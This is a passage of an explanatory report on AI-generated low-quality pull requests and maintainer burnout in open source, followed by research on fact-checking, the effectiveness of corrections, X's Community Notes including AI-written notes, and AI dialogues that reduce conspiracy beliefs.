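Much of the slop appeared after the period those data cover. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature repositories for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "AI spam" in their title or label. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories, up to the end of July 2026. The monthly count stayed at five or fewer until the summer of 2025, then rose to 50 in October and 342 in May 2026. About nine in ten of the 1,786 date from 2026.

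Two repositories received 42% of the flagged pull requests. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, received 454, and Click, a tool for building command-line programs, received 291. Half of the affected repositories received fewer than five. Raskin and colleagues counted 1,074 accounts, most of which sent only one flagged pull request, so banning an account after its first offence would have stopped few of them.

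The count is a lower bound because it depends on maintainers using particular words. The search misses any bad pull request that a maintainer closes without renaming or labelling it. Some projects may use other words, and some contributors or maintainers delete the evidence. Seven of the pull requests disappeared while Raskin and colleagues were studying them. Part of the rise may also reflect the spread of the word "slop", which few maintainers would have used in 2024. Maintainers can also mistake people's poor work for AI output, so the set may include some of it.

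Maintainers rejected nearly all of the flagged pull requests, merging only 11. Those they closed unmerged stayed open for a median of about six hours, and the median flagged pull request received one comment. Neither figure measures how much effort maintainers spent on reviewing. The six hours include any time before a maintainer noticed the pull request, and reading it may have taken two minutes or an hour. A maintainer who reads carefully and closes without comment leaves no record of the effort.

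If each took 15 minutes to read, all 1,786 flagged contributions would have taken about 450 hours over two years, including about 110 hours at Transformers. A repository with five would have lost little more than an hour. The real total must be higher because the count misses so much slop, but flagged slop was a serious burden for a few projects and a nuisance for most of the others affected.

Maintainers cannot identify slop by its size. Raskin and colleagues found that the median flagged pull request changed 37 lines in two files. The median was also two files in the 2014 study they used for comparison, which covered nearly 167,000 pull requests, about 85% of them merged. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests were linked to an issue, so most were at least presented as addressing something that somebody had raised.

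The reasons maintainers gave show that rejecting a pull request can require detailed knowledge of the project. In 42 cases the program would not build, which a machine can detect. But 76 pull requests duplicated another that was still open, 64 contained a fix that did not solve the problem, and 92 made changes that the maintainer considered pointless. Code in the last three groups may run without errors. Maintainers gave no reason for rejecting 439 pull requests, most of them in Transformers and Click. In 117 cases the only reason they gave was that the work looked AI-generated.

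### What reviewers object to

Baltes and colleagues analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, collected in September 2025. Many of the writers were complaining about co-workers, not strangers. One described a team of six reviewers who received 30 pull requests a day. Another felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Some said that their co-workers pasted review comments straight back into an AI tool, which left the reviewer to do the thinking.

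Baltes and colleagues found the posts by searching for the phrase "AI slop", so nearly everyone in the sample already thought there was a problem. The posts can show what reviewers dislike but not how many of them dislike it. Many of the writers did not object to AI itself, but expected whoever submitted the code to have read it, to understand it and to take the blame if it failed. One reviewer refused a colleague's change after asking what the code did and learning that the colleague didn't know.

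Rahman and colleagues found the same attitude among a broader group, recruited from open-source projects and LinkedIn. Most respondents would not reject a pull request just because AI wrote it. When asked about newcomers suspected of sending AI-written code and then vanishing, only 13% said they would close work that looked like unmodified AI output. The most common answer, chosen by 56%, was to ask the contributor, before reviewing the change, to show that they understood it.

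Respondents set extra conditions for AI-written pull requests, and only 19% said they applied the same entry criteria whoever had written the code. Two-thirds wanted the tests to pass before they looked at an AI-written pull request, and 57% wanted a clear description. A vague, generic description was the most common reason for putting off such a pull request, chosen by 65%. About half would put off a very large change that the author had not broken into parts.

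Since AI can write a good description, reviewers now give more weight to things that are harder to fake. When judging a newcomer's AI-written pull request, 82% rated a professional response to the first feedback as highly influential, compared with 81% for evidence of testing and only 23% for an active GitHub profile. AI can also write replies to feedback, so a professional response may not remain a useful signal.

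The respondents' main complaint was that work shifted from authors to reviewers. One wrote that a pull request which "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour" is unfair. Rahman and colleagues call the shifted work *reviewability debt*. The reviewer has to work out the purpose of the code, find evidence that it works and decide who will maintain it, because the author did none of this. Several respondents had stopped writing long, instructive comments on what looked like raw AI output and now checked only whether the code was safe to merge.

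Most respondents (78%) said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. About a quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem, a third called them a minor issue, and the remaining four in ten or so reported neither.

Reviewers may describe themselves as fairer than they are. Some maintainers reject pull requests on appearance, including the 117 closed only because they looked AI-generated, and some projects ban AI code outright. Rahman and colleagues also recruited partly from repositories where AI agents were already active, and reviewers there may be more used to AI code than most.

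### A company that doubled its output

The results can be much better when the people submitting AI-written code work for the organisation that has to maintain it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output with AI. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them.

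The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI and cannot tell how much of the rest of the gain AI caused. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. Soon after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

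This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a weak test for slower damage. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change. Revert counts therefore miss faults that nobody has found, faults that a later change repairs, and code that is merely hard to maintain. People were also examining less of the code, so they had fewer chances to notice faults.

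The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company coped mostly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one review comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

If the volume of pull requests tripled, the number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, even though their share fell to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

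Human reviewers also write fewer comments per line of public code than they used to, at least at organisations that work on AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public repositories of 224 such organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests with no sign of AI use, the figure was 46%. The decline may mean that people read the code less carefully, or that automated reviewers now catch the small faults.

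Most open-source projects could not easily copy the company's solution. The company's developers know the code, are available to answer questions about it later, and lose their colleagues' goodwill if they submit poor code. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools. A volunteer project that receives code from a stranger has none of these advantages. Even compared with other companies, this one was unusually favourable to AI, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound on what others should expect.

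### Rules for AI contributions

Open-source projects have begun to write rules on the use of AI in contributions. Hora and colleagues found such rules in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and added those of 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83% permit or encourage AI in code and 15% forbid it. In an earlier count of 118 policies, reported in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), 78% were permissive, so there is no sign of a general turn against AI.

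Projects that permit AI use usually set conditions. Two-thirds of the policies require a person to review, test or be able to explain the code, and almost half require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Disclosure rules may achieve little where nobody can enforce them. Only 14% of the contributors in Raskin and colleagues' set had disclosed AI use at the outset, though not all of those projects required it.

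More projects forbid AI in conversation (28%) than in code (15%). The database project DuckDB, for example, accepts only comments written by people and may hide any that seem AI-generated. Restricting conversation more often than code makes sense if maintainers use the conversation to find out whether the contributor understands the change, though it would seem odd if their worry were bad code.

Some projects have much harsher rules. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, keep a public list of people who have sent bad AI work and block them from contributing again. Mypy, a tool that checks Python code, closes pull requests from new contributors if AI wrote most of the code with little human input. PocketBase, a database program, temporarily accepted pull requests only from existing collaborators. GitHub has made such measures easier by letting projects limit how many pull requests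 an outsider can have open, or turn pull requests off.

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about possible countermeasures and then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" and the researchers' estimate of the effort each countermeasure requires.

| Countermeasure | Support | Effort |
|---|---|---|
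| Stricter automatic tests before human review | 73% | Low |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs, unreviewed | 71% | Low |
| Checking that contributors understand their code | 67% | Medium |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% | Low |
| Asking for a plan or permission before review | 62% | Medium |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's purpose | 60% | Medium |
| Flagging risky submissions by account age, size and similar clues | 58% | Medium |
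| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | High |
| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | 43% | High |
| Requiring a verified identity or an endorsement | 39% | High |
| Sharing the sorting among more people | 34% | High |

Support falls as effort rises, which is understandable in projects whose maintainers are already short of time, some to the point of burnout. But Afroz and colleagues worry that this leads to a "rigidity trap". Closing every contribution that shows a warning sign protects reviewers today, but it most affects the clumsy first attempts that projects used to welcome. Contributors take a long time to become maintainers, so a project could seem healthy for years while losing the people who would have become its maintainers.

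The worry is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it is happening. Afroz and colleagues did not compare newcomers' later careers at strict and lenient projects, and the merge rate of one-time contributors fell before most of the written rules appeared. Some of those rejected in 2025 would not have come back even without AI. Robles and German point out that AI also helps some newcomers understand unfamiliar code and express their ideas clearly.

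The two surveys suggest a gap between what reviewers want to do and what projects write into their rules. Most of Rahman and colleagues' respondents wanted to give a suspected newcomer some way to earn a review. Yet in the policies that Hora and colleagues read, closing pull requests with little or no review was by far the most common measure against slop, with 91 of 188 instances. Asking a stranger to explain their code takes a maintainer's time even when the answer is bad, whereas closing the request takes one click. Afroz and colleagues suggest asking contributors a few questions that are easy for anyone who has worked with the project, such as which alternatives they tried and why those failed, but leave open how soon AI agents would learn to answer them.

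## What surveys say about burnout among maintainers

Pull request counts measure how much work reaches maintainers, but most of the evidence on whether that work is wearing them out comes from surveys.

In *Burnout in Open Source*, the psychologist Miranda Heath defines *burnout* as exhaustion of physical and mental energy, typically associated with work. People who are burnt out can't push themselves to make an effort, and their work gets worse. They may become cynical about their work or doubt their own worth. They feel emotionally drained and are quick to anger or panic. The risk rises when work takes more energy than pay, support, freedom and enjoyment restore.

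The best-known measure of burnout is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which the psychologists Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. The original version lists 22 statements about work, and people rate how often each applies to them, from never to every day. They get separate scores for emotional exhaustion, detachment from the people they serve and sense of accomplishment.

Overwork can lead to burnout, but some people work long hours on a project they enjoy without burning out, and a volunteer who spends five hours a week answering insults might burn out. A maintainer who loses interest may have found something better to do. People also think about quitting for reasons unrelated to exhaustion, such as a new job or a baby.

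### Tidelift's surveys

The most quoted figures come from Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers and so has an interest in showing that they need money. It surveyed maintainers in early 2021, in November and December 2022, and in mid-2024. The second survey (Tidelift, 2023) recruited 339 respondents through the company's email lists and social media. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists and 44% had no co-maintainer.

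In that survey, 22% said they had quit maintaining a project, and another 36% had considered it. The total of 58% is close to the figures for 2021 (59%) and 2024 (60%), which Chris Grams of Tidelift reports in *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless*.

Tidelift asked maintainers who had quit or considered quitting for their reasons, and let them choose more than one. The 2021 figures come from Grams (2021), in *Finding #5*.

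| Reason for quitting or considering it | Early 2021 | Late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Other things in life and work took priority | 60% | 54% |
| Lost interest | 45% | 51% |
| Burnout | 50% | 44% |
| Not paid enough to make it worthwhile | 32% | 38% |
| Took too much time | 44% | 36% |
| Did not enjoy maintenance work | 31% | 34% |
| Overwhelmed by users' demands | 28% | 27% |

Burnout was the second most common reason in 2021 and the third in late 2022, behind competing priorities and loss of interest. About 26% of all respondents in late 2022 (44% of 58%) gave burnout as a reason. Respondents decided for themselves what "burnout" meant. Some who ticked "lost interest" may have been burnt out, because exhausted people often stop caring about their work.

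### Limits of the quitting figures

Tidelift asked about quitting *a* project, and 84% of its 2022 respondents maintained more than one. Someone who handed over one of five projects would count as having quit. But the survey included only people who still maintained at least one project, so it missed everyone who had left open source. The 22% therefore doesn't measure how many maintainers leave open source. In a talk at FOSDEM in 2026, Heath misquoted the survey, saying that 60% of more than 400 developers had considered quitting open source. The 60% included people who had already quit, and the question was about quitting a single project.

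The question also had no time limit, so a maintainer who dropped a project in 2012 could still answer yes in 2024. In that year's survey, 45% of respondents had been maintainers for over ten years, so even a sudden wave of departures might barely change the total.

Many maintainers who consider quitting stay. Some respondents in 2021 said they felt a duty to their users, and one had found good co-maintainers. Others took a break or did less. One described doing "the lowest level maintenance until I either give up completely" or recover the enthusiasm. A project can lose most of a maintainer's effort this way without anyone quitting.

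Self-selection could also bias the results in either direction, because exhausted maintainers may be keen to answer a survey about their working lives or too tired to bother. When Heath asked her FOSDEM audience who had experienced burnout, more hands went up than she expected, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk on burnout.

The mix of respondents also changed. Grams explains in *The open source maintainer community is getting grayer* that Tidelift sent free T-shirts to respondents anywhere in the world in 2021 but only to those in certain regions in later years. The share of respondents from Asia fell from 24% to 13% and then 8%, and the share under 26 fell from 25% to 12% and then 10%.

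Even with random samples of this size, the difference between two surveys would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a real rise of five points between 2022 and 2024 could easily have gone unnoticed.

Answers to a single question can also shift with the options offered. In 2021, 45% of respondents said that maintenance added to their personal stress. The figure rose to 54% in late 2022 and fell to 43% in 2024. Tidelift thinks the figure changed because it removed the option "feel underappreciated or like the work is thankless" from the 2022 survey and later restored it. A full burnout questionnaire that used the same statements every time would be less vulnerable to this.

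### What maintainers said about AI in 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the second survey was under way, so the answers describe maintainers' lives before AI could have changed them much. Refuting errors was a source of stress before chatbots added to the burden. One respondent complained about people who sent in doubtful security reports and left maintainers to debunk them "with lots of effort if invalid".

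By mid-2024 Tidelift was asking about AI directly. Grams's *AI-based coding tools are thriving, and maintainers have some valid concerns* reports that 45% of maintainers expected AI coding tools to affect their work negatively, 31% positively and 24% neither. 64% said they would be less willing to review and accept a contribution if they knew it was made with AI, and 9% said they would be more willing.

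These answers are mostly forecasts and attitudes, but some maintainers described an increase they had already seen. One called the growth in spam pull requests, comments and false positives "enormous and very frustrating". But another maintainer said GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had revived their interest in their own projects by taking over the dull parts.

The last of these surveys took place about a year before AI slop began to rise in the data that Raskin and colleagues collected. Well before that rise, about six in ten maintainers had quit a project or considered quitting one. Maintainers were therefore already under strain when AI slop increased, but Tidelift's figures cannot show that AI caused the strain.

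### Heath's study of burnout

Heath studied why developers burn out. She reviewed the academic literature, analysed more than 50 articles, podcasts and discussions by people in open source, and interviewed developers. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* reports that she interviewed seven, and that the software company Sentry funded the work through a campaign to get companies to pay maintainers.

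Heath identified six causes:

- difficulty getting paid
- workload and time commitment
- unrewarding maintenance work
- toxic behaviour in the community
- an excessive sense of responsibility
- pressure to prove oneself

Most surveys of burnout among maintainers have little to do with AI. The dated quotations from developers in *Opinionated summary of the report on Burnout in Open Source Software Communities*, a forum post, are from 2015 to 2019. One developer from that period received thousands of emails, some from people who told their life stories to explain why they needed a particular feature.

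Heath thinks AI makes two of the causes of burnout worse. It adds to maintainers' workload by making pull requests easier to produce, and it takes over some of the creative part of programming. People are left to look for errors in "deceptively competent looking code". She thinks these roles should be reversed if work is to be enjoyable.

A study of this kind can find plausible causes, but it can't measure how common burnout is or how much each cause contributes. Developers who write publicly about burnout are unlikely to be typical. Heath takes prevalence figures from other people's surveys, including a 2023 survey in which 73% of 26,348 developers said they had experienced burnout at some point in their careers. That survey covered commercial as well as open-source programmers, so it doesn't show that burnout is more common in open source.

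### Surveys from 2026

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes and other open-source software for running programs across many computers. In April, CNCF (2026) published interim results from a survey on AI, with 133 respondents from nearly 100 projects. Organisers recruited at least some of them through project mailing lists. For example, Pomponio (2026) used the mailing list for Kubeflow, a machine-learning project, in *Survey on the State of AI-Assisted Development*.

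The respondents seemed fairly relaxed about AI-generated contributions. Most reviewed them in the usual way, and over a quarter preferred to ask contributors to improve such code rather than reject it. Very few automatically rejected work they suspected was AI-generated. Respondents did worry about the burden on reviewers, security flaws and licensing, and over half wanted contributors to always disclose AI use. However, most respondents wrote code or ran build systems, and many may rarely review strangers' work. The interim results contain no figures on hours, burnout or departures.

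A Linux Foundation survey published in October found that AI slop affects large projects most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). The survey estimates that a quarter of open-source pull requests are slop, according to Goodtech's *Un quart des pull requests open source sont du « AI slop »*. The concentration in large projects fits what Raskin and colleagues found.

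People who rank burnout as a top concern are not necessarily burnt out themselves. The concern is also not new, as 45% of respondents to an earlier community survey by Intel named maintainer burnout as their top challenge. Rahman and colleagues and Afroz and colleagues surveyed reviewers and found that they had more work and wanted countermeasures, but neither group measured exhaustion on a psychological scale.

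### First-hand accounts from 2026

Maintainers' accounts from 2026 connect AI to strain much more directly. In February, Rémi Verschelde, one of the main maintainers of the free video game engine Godot, wrote that AI slop was becoming "increasingly draining and demoralizing", as PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* reported. Several times a day, he and his colleagues had to wonder whether a newcomer had written the code, understood it or tested it. If the code was wrong, they could not tell whether AI had produced it or a beginner had made an honest mistake. He did not know how long they could keep helping newcomers as they had. He was also appealing for donations to pay more maintainers, which gave him a reason to stress the problem, though others at Godot described it in similar terms.

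Godot (2026) announced stricter rules on 30 June, a date reported in Outlook Respawn's *Godot Bans AI-Generated Code With Stricter Contributor Rules* (2026). It said it had been short of qualified reviewers for years and had "successfully ignored" the problem. According to the project, AI then increased pull requests, while the number of reviewers and the work of reviewing stayed the same.

AI also took away part of the reward of reviewing. The work is tedious, but Godot's reviewers could feel that they were teaching someone who might become a maintainer. If their feedback goes to a machine instead, they find it much harder to justify giving up their free time. In Heath's terms, the work now drains more energy and gives less back. An hour spent on slop may therefore do more harm than an hour spent teaching a beginner, a difference that can't be measured by counting hours.

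Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the data-processing project Apache DataFusion, writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) that the number and size of pull requests have overwhelmed him over the past 12 months. Some contributors sent ten or more in a day. His comments often got what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes, and he doubted that anyone learned from the exchange. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that fifteen maintainers who met at the EuroPython conference repeatedly brought up the loss of human connection.

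In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), Miguel de Icaza reports that AI-written fixes to his terminal library have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right in about a year. He estimates that 80% of the library's pull requests involve AI. Users who once sent him bug reports to deal with in his spare time now send patches. He still finds it enraging when someone pastes his review comments into a chatbot and sends back whatever it produces, though this happens only occasionally.

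These accounts are better evidence than Tidelift's surveys on whether AI has added to the strain, because the writers lived through the change and can say what was different. They make a convincing case that it has, at least on some popular projects, but they cannot show how common this is or whether the writers would score highly on a burnout questionnaire. They also do not show a wave of departures. Lamb says he is "not ready to rage-quit open source" and will concentrate on reviewing code from people who use the software. Godot changed its rules, and Stenberg's team at curl took a month off from security reports.

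### Data that could isolate AI's effect

Tidelift took a new sample each time. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need *panel data*, repeated measurements of the same people. Every few months, each maintainer would fill in a standard burnout questionnaire and report their hours spent on reviewing, coding and other tasks, along with any changes in pay, jobs and family life. Researchers would count contributions from project records, and reviewers would judge which were slop. The researchers would also have to keep in touch with maintainers who left, since without them the group would look healthier than it was.

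They could then compare two groups of maintainers:

estimated effect = change in burnout where slop rose sharply − change in burnout where it barely rose

If exhaustion scores rose by six points in the first group and two in the second, the estimated effect of the extra slop would be four points. Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a bad year for programming jobs. But the projects that receive the most slop are often large and famous, and their maintainers may face other growing pressures. A stronger test would be to recruit projects that want a slop filter, give it to a randomly chosen half first, and see whether their maintainers' scores improve.

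GitHub's *Inside the research* describes a study in which open-source developers with access to Copilot did more coding and less project management, most strongly in the first year. The study covered people using AI, not those reviewing its output. Tilburg University plans to combine GitHub data with surveys and interviews about the burden on maintainers in its project *Understanding the Negative Impact of AI on Open Source Software Development Communities*. Heath (2026) is studying whether AI coding worsens or relieves burnout.

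A panel survey of maintainers that starts now would have no burnout scores from before the surge in AI-generated submissions. GitHub's records go back that far and show when a maintainer stopped reviewing or merging code, but not why.

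## Correcting misinformation in public

A fact-checker, unlike a maintainer closing a pull request, has to convince people who may already believe the claim. Many of them will never see the correction.

### How a professional fact-check works

Suppose a popular post says that a new flu vaccine killed 500 people in a month. Juneja and Mitra (2022) interviewed 26 people from 16 fact-checking teams and found that the work involves editors, in-house and outside fact-checkers, and researchers, among others. A check of the vaccine claim would go roughly like this:

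1. An editor chooses the claim. Evidence has to be able to settle it, and it should be spreading widely or likely to do harm.
2. A fact-checker traces the claim to its source. The 500 deaths might come from a public database where doctors report any death after a vaccination, whatever the cause.
3. The fact-checker asks experts what the figure means. If a million people with a yearly death rate of 3% took the vaccine, about 2,500 would die within a month anyway, so 500 reports would not show that the vaccine killed anyone.
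4. The fact-checker writes an article that explains this to readers who know no epidemiology.
5. One or more editors test the reasoning, check the sources and agree on a verdict.
6. The organisation publishes the article and tries to get it in front of people who saw the post.

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) notes that members must document their sources well enough for others to repeat the check.

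*The Quest to Automate Fact-Checking* (Hassan and colleagues, 2015) estimates that a typical article takes about one day to research and write, so Jeff Yates's three days on the pineapple importer's video was long but not absurdly so. *Hoaxy* (Shao and colleagues, 2016) found a delay of some 10 to 20 hours between people sharing misinformation on Twitter and sharing fact-checks of it. Both figures are old, and AI tools may have shortened some of the steps since. Neither paper measured how long it took to make the false claims, so these figures can't test Brandolini's factor of ten.

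### Whether corrections change minds

People often go on relying on information after learning that it was wrong, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) describes an experiment in which participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Participants generally remembered the correction, yet many still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the smoke and explosions. They did so less when the correction came with another cause, such as arson. This is probably because a retraction alone leaves the event unexplained, so people fall back on the only explanation they have.

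Researchers usually express the effect of a correction as *d*, the difference in average score between people who read the correction and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If *d* is 0.29, the average person who read the correction has a more accurate belief than about 61% of those who did not.

The main papers pooling the results of many correction experiments are *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), *How to Unring the Bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), *Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) and *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023). Walter and Murphy reported correlations, which the table converts to d.

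| Meta-analysis | Kind of misinformation | People | Effect of correction (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Mostly supplied by the experimenters | 6,878 | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Walter and Murphy | All kinds | 23,604 | 0.75 |
| Walter and Murphy | Invented for the experiment | part of the above | 1.09 |
| Walter and Murphy | Already circulating in the real world | part of the above | 0.28 |
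| Walter and colleagues | Political claims | 20,963 | 0.29 |
| Chan and Albarracín | Scientific claims | 60,861 | 0.19 |

Corrections work well on falsehoods that participants first saw a few minutes earlier, but much less well on those they already believed before the study. For scientific claims, the margin of error for the effect of corrections includes zero. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes the effects in this literature as reliable but typically modest, and says they often shrink or vanish among committed believers.

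Estimates of how much influence misinformation retains after a correction also disagree. Chan and colleagues found a large effect, between 0.75 and 1.06. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) found an average equivalent to only about 0.1.

In Walter and Murphy's data, corrections that offered a coherent alternative account worked better than those that only checked the facts or attacked the source's credibility. Chan and Albarracín found that detailed corrections were more effective. Walter and colleagues found weaker effects when a fact-check refuted only part of a claim or used a graphic "truth scale". Providing an alternative account or more detail takes extra work. For the vaccine claim, the fact-checker would have to explain why the database contains 500 deaths, which takes longer than saying that the claim is false.

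For some years, people also worried that corrections could make matters worse. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler reported that American conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction, a result known as the *backfire effect*. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people and could not reliably produce the effect, even on the most partisan issues. Backfire may still occur in particular cases, but it is not a good general reason to avoid correcting people. More often, corrections fail because they change beliefs too little or reach too few people.

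### Cost per correction and cost per person persuaded

A fact-check takes the same effort to write whether ten people read it or a million. What it costs to change one person's mind depends on who reads it:

cost per person persuaded = cost of the correction ÷ (believers reached × share who change their minds)

Suppose a fact-check takes eight hours to write and changes the minds of 10% of the believers who read it. If it reaches 2,000 believers, it persuades 200 people, at 2.4 minutes of work each. If nearly all its readers already doubt the claim and only 50 believe it, it persuades five people, at 96 minutes each. These figures are invented, but they show why writing a fact-check faster may help less than getting it to people who believe the claim. The fact-check may also have benefits not counted here, such as warning people who have not yet met the claim.

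### How quickly Community Notes appear

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is meant to show corrections to people who believe the misinformation. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to qualify.

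Public corrections take time. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the median wait between a post and its first helpful note was 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours because some posts waited much longer. Chuai and colleagues, cited in *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026), found a median of 18.1 hours, while on average half of a post's reposts came within about 6.25 hours. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) puts the typical wait at 15 hours, by which time a post has reached about 80% of its audience. Only 13.5% of helpful notes were in place by a post's half-life.

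Slaughter and colleagues found that a post received 46% fewer reposts after X attached a note, and Chuai and colleagues found a 62% reduction in spread. But the effect on total spread depends on when the note appears. A note that halves later spread prevents 40% of the total if it arrives after 20% of the spread, but only 10% if it arrives after 80%.

Most Community Notes never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes up to July 2024. X displayed 10% of them, and 30% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so only 7% appeared and stayed. Some of the others were bad notes that raters were right to stop, and some were on posts that did not need a note.

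*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) splits the delay in correcting health misinformation into two stages. It took 10.4 hours for someone to write a note on the median post, and another 7.2 hours for the note to get a verdict. Writing took longer than rating, which suggests that faster writers could help, but faster writing would not fix the fact that 88% of these notes never received enough votes for any verdict.

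### Notes written by AI

X began accepting notes from AI systems in September 2025, after the period that most of these measurements cover. People still decide which notes to show. The largest AI writer belongs to X's Community Notes team, which describes it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved, while using 22% of the ratings. The team is assessing its own product, though X publishes the notes and ratings.

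The system reduces the work for raters by discarding most of the notes it drafts. Over 28 days, its largest feed supplied 682,889 posts that users had in some way questioned. A statistical model picked out 116,649 that seemed likely to earn a helpful note. The AI drafted notes for 76,787 of these, but other AI models rejected most of the drafts, and it submitted notes on 8,981 posts. Of those posts, 946 got a helpful note. The system also deletes a note after as few as three ratings if the note looks unlikely to succeed.

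AI has increased the supply of corrections. The daily number of helpful notes, from people and AI together, rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI, so many of those posts might have had none without AI. On another 30%, only people had proposed notes.

The gain in speed is harder to judge. When both this system and another writer covered a post, the system's note came first 60% of the time. But the system starts only after users have questioned a post. The median post was about three hours old when it entered the largest feed and ten hours old for the smallest, where demand for a note was strongest. Rating the note then takes more time.

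Arora and colleagues report that the number of submitted notes rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The total number of ratings hardly changed, so the average note received 35% fewer. AI has made corrections much easier to write, but people still have to judge them and have no more time to do so than before.

X has also asked volunteers to improve AI drafts. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that these notes improved with feedback, but only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and most people who rated the first version did not return to rate the second. But 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note, so some of these notes filled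 a gap.

### How accurate the AI notes are

Allen and colleagues directly checked human-written notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97% entirely accurate. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, the best field comparison of AI and human notes, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Their comparison relies on the opinions of volunteer raters instead of a direct check of accuracy.

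Raters of all political leanings rated the AI notes higher on average than the human notes, with the smallest gap among those on the right. When the same person rated both kinds of note on a post, the two tied 71% of the time. The AI note won 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note won 13.2%.

Raters who found fault with a note could give reasons. They called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes (24% and 23% of such ratings). They were less likely to call AI notes biased or badly sourced, but more likely to say that no note was necessary (37% against 26%). The AI often took a joke, satire or opinion literally and corrected it, which can waste raters' time even when the correction is accurate.

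Reusing old notes might avoid some of this work, since the same falsehoods keep coming back. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had helpful notes on X and found 140 of them on Bluesky. Nearly half of the matching posts appeared after the note was ready, so a correction could have gone up at once. An AI system could search a million posts for about $151. However, only 73% of its matches were right, and two human judges initially disagreed on about a quarter of the matches. Automatic reuse would attach many notes to posts they don't fit, unless someone checked each match.

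### Conversations with AI about conspiracy theories

A chatbot can respond to each person's reasons for a belief, which a note can't do and few experts have time to do. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

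The effects in the two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15, several times the usual effect of correcting real-world misinformation. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

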